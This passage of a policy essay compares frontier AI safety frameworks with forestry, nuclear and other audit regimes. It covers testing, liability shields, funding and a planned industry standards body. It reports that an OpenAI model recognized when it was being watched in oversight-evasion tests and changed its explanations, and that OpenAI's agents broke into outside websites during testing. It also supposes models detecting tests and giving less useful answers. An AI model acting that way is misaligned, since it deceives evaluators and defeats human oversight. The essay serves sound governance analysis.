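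Ball considers this speed a reason to prefer private rules, since governments adapt slowly. But private bodies can be slow too, as ICANN has been with its abuse rules. A developer can revise its framework quickly because it needs nobody's consent, but for the same reason it can easily weaken the framework.

### No premium for safety, and risks before release

Some coffee buyers pay more for a certified bag, but few AI customers would pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Businesses do pay for a model that won't leak their data, which is a different kind of safety. Amodei, whom thezvi quotes, says customers sometimes push a company's rivals to copy its responsible practices, though his main example is pressure from job candidates.

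Customers who dislike safeguards can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mozilla estimated in September that these were just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The lack of a premium counts against the frameworks, though perhaps not by much, since the premium for certified timber did not lead to a large reduction in deforestation.

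Timber and diamond rules take effect when someone sells or ships a product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a check on products for sale could have missed the danger. Withholding a model from release doesn't remove this risk if the company keeps using it internally. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release the strongest models the companies have in-house. A safety label would therefore miss much of the risk, and inspectors would have to look at how the company works, as INPO's do.

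### Rare disasters and models that notice tests

A good safety record proves little when disasters are rare, and AI has a shorter record than nuclear power and fewer companies to learn from. Near misses are more informative. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties for those who do. An Australian government review recommended exploring similar protections for people who report AI incidents and near misses, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Without such protection, a company has a reason not to count incidents, because the count can be used against it. California's complaint, for example, relies partly on a count of incidents that OpenAI supplied.

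Lawsuits are also a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose at most $1 trillion, so they have too little reason to prevent the other $4 trillion.

The most serious difference is that an AI model may learn to behave differently when it is tested, without anyone intending it. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, by programming its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it. Tom's Hardware reports that in one OpenAI safety test, the share of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. But in tests of whether Astra could evade oversight, it began to recognize when it was being watched and changed its explanations. OpenAI says Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Even so, testers now have to ask how much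 of a better score comes from better behavior and how much from the model recognizing the test.

### A few competitors in rival countries

A few companies build the most capable models, and Ball points out that governments can monitor so few firms without hiring many more officials. INPO also had few members, but they barely competed with each other at first, whereas an AI developer that pauses may lose customers to a rival.

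AI companies that agree to slow down together could break antitrust law. Under the White House accord, the companies will meet regularly to set standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this provision could serve as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted, but that is uncertain because the accord has no legal force.

Governments compete as well. Trump has used the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A regulator that closes a nuclear reactor doesn't usually worry that doing so will give another country a military advantage. However, The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must* reports that more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration in September calling for binding government oversight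 to replace corporate self-regulation. The small number of AI companies helps, but rivalry between companies and between states probably outweighs that benefit.

### Chips, testers and shared blame

AI safety frameworks have some advantages over the earlier regimes. One is that developers depend on advanced chips, which few companies can make. Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centers. A government could in principle use the same controls against a company that ignores safety rules.

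Control over chips is a weaker lever than ICANN's control of the root file. A supplier can't take back chips it has sold, and it loses revenue whenever it refuses a customer. A cloud company could cut off a developer at once, but Google is both. Suppliers may also be unwilling to enforce safety rules. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李) reports that a White House plan for a public-private AI regulator stalled after Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed it. Control over chips will therefore do little for safety unless a government decides to use it.

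Outside testers are also more capable than many of the auditors in earlier regimes. The auditors who visited Rana Plaza were not engineers. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, hired staff from Google DeepMind and other leading developers. It has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The British government funds the institute, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, though it still depends on them for access.

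One company's accident can also hurt the others. After OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, Australia announced in November that it would legislate mandatory protections that apply to every frontier AI company operating there. The government had not published a draft law when the law firm Piper Alderman wrote about the plan, but the announcement gave OpenAI's competitors a reason to care how OpenAI tests its agents.

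### Whether nuclear power is the closer match

Several of these features make AI look more like nuclear power than forestry. Simpson and colleagues make the fullest case for learning from nuclear power and aviation. They argue from incident statistics, regulatory documents and case histories that industry groups were key to improving safety in both industries. However, the American nuclear record can't establish that the groups were key without a comparison group. They make five recommendations to AI industry groups and two to national regulators.

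| | Certified forests | Nuclear plants under INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Many, with rival labels to choose from | A few dozen, all members | A handful |
| What inspectors need to see | Land and records | How people run a plant | Models, computers and how staff use them |
| Competition between members | Ordinary | Little at first | Intense |
| Cost of one company's accident to the others | Small | Could close every plant | New laws and investigations |
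| Who can stop the work | The state that grants the logging permit | The NRC | No licensing agency in the United States |

The last row shows the main weakness of the nuclear analogy. INPO gained real influence over Philadelphia Electric at Peach Bottom only after the NRC had shut the plant. AI developers could copy INPO's inspections exactly and still lack a regulator with the power to shut them down.

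Nuclear engineers also know what a meltdown is and which failures lead to one. Ball writes that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, so experienced peers who visit a developer may disagree about what safe practice looks like. A model, unlike a reactor, can be copied, so a thief with its weights can run it anywhere, beyond the reach of any inspector.

The nuclear industry is a better guide than forestry to what AI inspectors should examine. But a developer can reject a voluntary audit and keep working, at the risk of some embarrassment, so forest labels better show what happens when a company refuses to cooperate.

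### A forest-style audit of an AI model

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. It hires an auditor, who follows the procedure of an FSC certifier.

1. The auditor needs a standard. The FSC's members have agreed on detailed indicators, but the AI auditor would probably have to use the developer's own definition of "real help". This is a weakness that an outside body could fix by writing a common standard.
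2. The auditor reads documents and interviews staff. This works about as well as it does in forestry. Employees can say whether the tests were rushed or whether a manager ignored a bad result.
3. The auditor inspects a sample. This step breaks.
4. The auditor asks for corrections and issues a certificate, with a visit every year. By the first visit, a developer that updates its model every week will have changed it about 50 times.

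A forest auditor can check 100 randomly chosen stretches of stream bank. If the loggers left the trees standing at all of them, the auditor can be about 95% confident that they broke the rule at no more than 3% of the stretches. Inspection doesn't change whether the trees are standing, and the unchecked stretches are much like the ones in the sample.

Suppose an auditor asks an AI model 300 dangerous questions and gets no useful answers. If the model gives a useful answer once in every 1,000 attempts on average, the auditor had a 74% chance of getting that result. An attacker who tries 5,000 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one useful answer. These figures are invented and assume that each attempt is independent. Asking more questions would help with this problem but not with two others. The attacker won't choose questions at random and may find a method the auditor never considered,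 such as training the model further on biology papers. The model might also detect the test and give less useful answers than it could.

Testers can prove that a model is able to do something by getting it to do it, but if they fail, the model may still be able to. A careful auditor would therefore test a version without filters, try to train it to do better, and certify only a narrow claim, such as "experts with this much time and access could not get useful help from this version".

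The forest procedure suits other claims better. An auditor can check who has access to the weights, whether staff followed the testing plan, and whether alarms work, much as a forest auditor checks safety equipment and training records. Unlike the emissions from Gujarat's chimneys, a saved copy of a model doesn't change over time, so a second team could repeat an auditor's tests months later and catch invented or careless results.

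### Better audits, and how to pay for them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to fix these problems. It proposes audits that cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Auditors would get secure access to confidential material, such as training processes and governance records, and could interview staff. Each finding would state its assumptions and expire when they no longer held, which addresses the problem of certificates that remain valid after the model they cover has been replaced.

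Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence an outsider can place in them. They recommend level 1, the best current practice, for frontier AI generally. They want the leading developers to soon reach level 2, which requires more access and relies less on what the company says. They concede that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but part of the example's third step would remain unsolved, because an honest company can be wrong about what its model can do.

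Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on one that Congress created after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The existing body inspects the firms that audit listed companies, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. The proposal is least definite about payment. They call for companies to disclose financial ties, for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several contributors work for organizations that test AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits, though they know the work better than most critics.

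Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would then pay the assessors. This resembles the central pool in the Gujarat trial, but the pool was only one part of that reform, so pooling the money might achieve little by itself. Developers could also leave the fund short of money if they were free to stop contributing.

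A law could specify who pays auditors, but one that only requires audits leaves that open. Illinois will require audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. Gujarat also required audits and got many false readings. The value of the Illinois audits will depend on who picks the auditors, who pays them and whether anyone rechecks their work. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 called for auditors to enroll with a state agency and for the public to have a way to report misconduct, which would make it harder for a disgraced auditor to keep working unnoticed.

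Senator Maria Cantwell's October outline would have a federal agency write safety standards and independent auditors check compliance before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Amodei's plan would leave testing to government agencies or licensed private testers. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, calls that plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. Limiting the rules to the largest developers would answer much of his objection but would leave out smaller models that can also be dangerous. The developers' renewed calls for oversight had produced no new laws by 2 December, according to Ya Libnan's article.

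### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball's proposal gives companies a reason to seek a certificate that customers won't pay for. The government would authorize private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. A certified developer would get protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when a customer misuses its model. The certifiers would judge the whole company rather than one model, so frequent model updates would not automatically make a certificate obsolete.

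If a criminal used a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients could sue the criminal, who probably has no money, but not the developer. Protecting certified developers from such lawsuits benefits the public only if certification prevents more harm than the lawsuits would have deterred. The protection would not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, since no customer was misusing the model. Certification would therefore have to prevent accidents inside a company without offering this protection as a reward, although the certifier would still examine internal practices.

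Ball wants several certifiers to compete so that governments can learn which approach works best. His proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The history of credit ratings suggests that those safeguards will have to be strong, especially if developers pay the certifiers. A lenient certifier would be selling access to a legal benefit, as a rating agency can.

The original 2025 text of California's SB 813 resembled Ball's idea but offered developers more protection. The attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI developers, and a developer could have used its certificate as a defense against claims for injury or property damage. Under Amodei's plan, by contrast, companies would remain liable for harm even when they had followed every safety rule. That gives them a reason to do more than the rules require, which matters when the rules may be out of date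 within months. But it also gives them less reason to volunteer, so it suits a mandatory system better.

### The standards body that developers are planning

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, the companies had not publicly confirmed a launch.

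The authority would set rules for reporting accidents, support outside testing before release, work out how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the Commerce Department's testing center. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be part of the first round. That would leave out some of the companies that customers could turn to for models with fewer safeguards. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, doubted that the new body would solve much and said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding another organization.

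The authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body, but federal law requires most brokers to join it, the SEC approves its rules, and it can fine members or bar them from the industry. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight and turned to a purely private body when a draft White House order failed to win enough support. The authority's enforcement powers remained undefined. Because no law backs the authority, a developer that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

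The developers had announced no arrangement for paying the auditors. FINRA's members fund it through fees, but a broker can't choose its examiner. If the new authority collected fees and assigned auditors itself, it would remove much of the dependence on clients that corrupted Gujarat's audits. That dependence would remain if the authority followed the FSC's model, only accrediting auditors and letting developers hire them.
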